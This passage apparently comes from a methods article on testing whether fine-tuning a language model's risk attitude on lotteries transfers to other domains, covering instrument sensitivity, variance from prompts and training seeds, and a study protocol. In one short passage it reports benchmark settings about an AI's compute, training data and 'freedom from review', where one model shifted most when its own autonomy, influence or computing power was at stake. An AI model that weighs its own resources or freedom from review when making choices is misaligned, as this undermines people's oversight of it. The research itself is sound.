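A gamble between two close amounts can also fail to show a change in r. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's r from 0 to 0.5 in every domain. For the gamble between nothing and $200, u falls from 0.5 to 0.25. For the one between $85 and $115, u falls by only about 0.02, which a list with ten steps would miss. If the lottery questions used wide gambles and the health questions used narrow ones, the same change in r would look like strong learning about lotteries and almost no transfer to health.

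One way to test an instrument's sensitivity is to make a change it should detect. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports how models given cautious, ordinary and aggressive prompts score on the Grable and Lytton questionnaire, a 13-question measure of financial risk tolerance. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

| Model | Cautious prompt | Ordinary prompt | Aggressive prompt |
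|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |

The three models score similarly with the ordinary prompt, but the instruction-tuned model's scores span about 27 points, while the other two models' scores span about 10. A 5-point change after fine-tuning would be less than a fifth of the instruction-tuned model's range and about half the range of the others.

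But prompts may only make a model play a part, so training directly on the domain left out of the original training would be a better comparison. Suppose training on lotteries lowers a model's willingness to take health risks by 0.2 on the rating scale, and the same amount of training on health decisions lowers it by 1.0. The transfer is then 20% of the effect of direct training. This percentage has no unit, so researchers can compare it across domains. If direct training also lowers the rating by only 0.2, the health questions aren't sensitive enough or the model is hard to change, and the small effect of lottery training isn't evidence of weak transfer.

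A fitted parameter also has to describe the model's choices before and after training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares many utility functions and finds that the best one predicts 94% of lottery choices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. Guessing would get about half right if the model chose each option equally often. If a parameter predicts choices that poorly, a change in it would be hard to interpret.

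### What happens across 21 settings

Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark shows roughly how much a model's answers vary between domains before any deliberate fine-tuning. It has 21 settings, each pairing a sure amount with a gamble at even odds. Eight settings use tokens and vary who receives them and what they affect. Six are stories about human matters such as medicine, farming and transport. The other seven are about things that matter to an AI system, such as computing power, training data and freedom from review.

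Several frontier models made almost the same choices in the stories as in bare gambles. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant shift in any setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted in only one, an investment decision for a teachers' pension fund. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 stories. It shifted most when its own autonomy, influence, energy supply or computing power was at stake.

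Older models were much more sensitive to the story. The setting shifted the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11, GPT-4o in 10 and DeepSeek V3 in five. Most of these models calculated the expected value correctly but gave more weight to details of the story.

If a newer model reduces every story to its payoffs and probabilities, fine-tuning that changes how it handles bare lotteries will probably change its answers to the stories too, because the calculation is the same. Questions about health or careers that don't state probabilities would be a harder test of whether the new attitude to risk has spread.

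Not every model is risk neutral with bare gambles. GLM-5.2 was the most cautious of the newer models on these, but close to risk neutral in the token settings and the stories about AI systems. That is a clear shift toward risk from its own baseline, but comparing the answers only with risk neutrality would suggest that the setting has almost no effect.

Who received the tokens mattered for five of the nine models. The table shows the certainty equivalents of a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, when the tokens had no further consequences.

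| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious on behalf of a human. Opus 5 valued the gamble 1.5 tokens lower for a human than for another AI, a difference of 15% of the expected value, which chance can't plausibly explain. Yet Mikaelson and colleagues conclude elsewhere that none of the token settings affected Opus 5, because its u was always within 0.04 of the baseline. If the gamble pays 0 or 20 tokens, that margin is 0.8 tokens in each direction, so the human and AI valuations can lie on opposite sides of the baseline, 1.5 tokens apart, and both count as unaffected. A before-and-after study could miss a change in the same way if it compared each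 version only with a common baseline and not with the other version.

The smallest detectable change also depends on the story. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded three stories in which a low outcome meant less of something, such as revenue, and u moved by 0.15 to 0.24. In three stories where a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved u by only 0.01 to 0.06. If fine-tuning shifted u by 0.1, the change would be noticeable in the bridge story but could easily be mistaken for an effect of wording in the revenue story.

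For models that switch sharply, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the spacing of the sure amounts limits how small a change the instrument can show. On a gamble between 0 and 20 tokens, a model with any r from just above 0 to 0.13 switches between 9 and 10 tokens. Only adding sure amounts between 9 and 10 would narrow that range.

Small changes aren't easier to see when a model switches less sharply. Swapping the order of the options moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and changing the answer format moved it by 0.43. Opus 5 is the least stable of the four frontier models Mikaelson and colleagues tested, according to their own numbers, although they call it the most stable.

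### Why more repeats stop helping

Suppose a researcher asks a trained model and a control what they would pay for gambles, and expresses the prices as percentages of expected value. The difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 6 points. Each model's answers to the same prompt also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she uses m prompts and collects n answers from each model to each prompt, the variance of the average difference is

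(6² + 2 × 10²/n) / m

With 8 prompts and 10 answers to each, the standard error is about 2.6 points. Collecting 1,000 answers to each prompt lowers it only to 2.1, and more answers to the same prompts would leave it there. With 32 prompts and 10 answers to each, the standard error is 1.3 points, and this takes 640 answers in total, compared with 16,000 for 8 prompts with 1,000 answers each.

This calculation treats the two fine-tuned models as fixed. Repeating the training with another random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, gives a somewhat different model. Suppose the average prices of models that share the same training examples vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With s training runs of each kind, the variance becomes

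2 × 4²/s + 6²/m + 2 × 10²/(m × n × s)

The study can reliably detect changes of at least about 2.8 standard errors. A real change of 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level, because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and the 80% chance requires 0.84 more. With only a few training runs, the 2.8 should be somewhat larger.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Training runs of each kind | Total answers | Smallest detectable change |
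|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 160 | 17 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1 | 16,000 | 17 points |
| 32 | 10 | 1 | 640 | 16 points |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 800 | 9 points |
| 32 | 10 | 5 | 3,200 | 8 points |
| 32 | 10 | 10 | 6,400 | 6 points |

The standard deviations are invented, but the pattern holds whenever training runs differ noticeably. With one run of each kind, neither 100 times as many answers nor four times as many prompts helps much. For a control that prices a 50% chance of $100 at $45, an extra discount of 17 points corresponds to a rise in r from 0.13 to about 0.31, and an extra discount of 8 points to a rise to about 0.22.

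Repeating a question is most useful when the model is nearly indifferent between the two options, but training changes which pairs meet that condition. Buchanan and Foster's original Llama is nearly indifferent when the riskier portfolio offers 4 more points of return and 440 more units of R, the average squared return. The version trained to 0.0001 chooses the riskier portfolio in such a pair about 98% of the time, so each answer provides only about 7% as much information as it would if the model chose each portfolio half the time.

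The two versions also need very different numbers of answers. Buchanan and Foster show that, for given questions and answer probabilities, the number of repeats needed to estimate β to a given precision is proportional to 1/κ², so a model with a κ of 0.039 needs about 660 times as many as one with a κ of 1. Reading the logits removes the need for repeats, but not the variation between prompts and between training runs.

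### A before-and-after test, step by step

A researcher who wants to know whether training on cautious insurance decisions affects choices about delayed payments could proceed as follows.

1. Choose one parameter to estimate and decide how large a change would matter, for example a change in k that would alter the assistant's advice on a typical pension question.

2. Write a few dozen prompts that vary the wording and the story, and use the same prompts for every model. Ask each question in both orders.

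3. Add questions in which one option is clearly better, and record how often the model chooses it. Scoring only whether the probability is above 50% would hide a large rise in κ.

4. Use at least two answer formats, including one that the training doesn't use. If the training examples end in A or B, also ask the model to name the later amount it would need. A change that appears only in the A or B questions may come from the format.

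5. Train one cautious model and one control as a pilot. Use them and the original to find each model's point of indifference and to estimate the variation between prompts. Place questions near all three points of indifference, then fix the list.

6. Train two or three more models of each kind to estimate the variation between runs, and calculate the smallest detectable change. If it is larger than the change that matters, add training runs or prompts before looking at the main result.

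7. Fine-tune new cautious and control models with several seeds each. Fine-tune a few more directly on decisions about delay, to learn how far these questions can move.

8. Estimate κ, position bias and the refusal rate for every model along with k. If the lottery questions show a change in r, allow for curved utility when estimating k.

9. Report the difference between the cautious models and the controls with a confidence interval that includes the variation between prompts and training runs. If the whole interval lies below the change that matters, the training had no important effect on these questions. If the interval includes both zero and the change that matters, the study was too small to tell.
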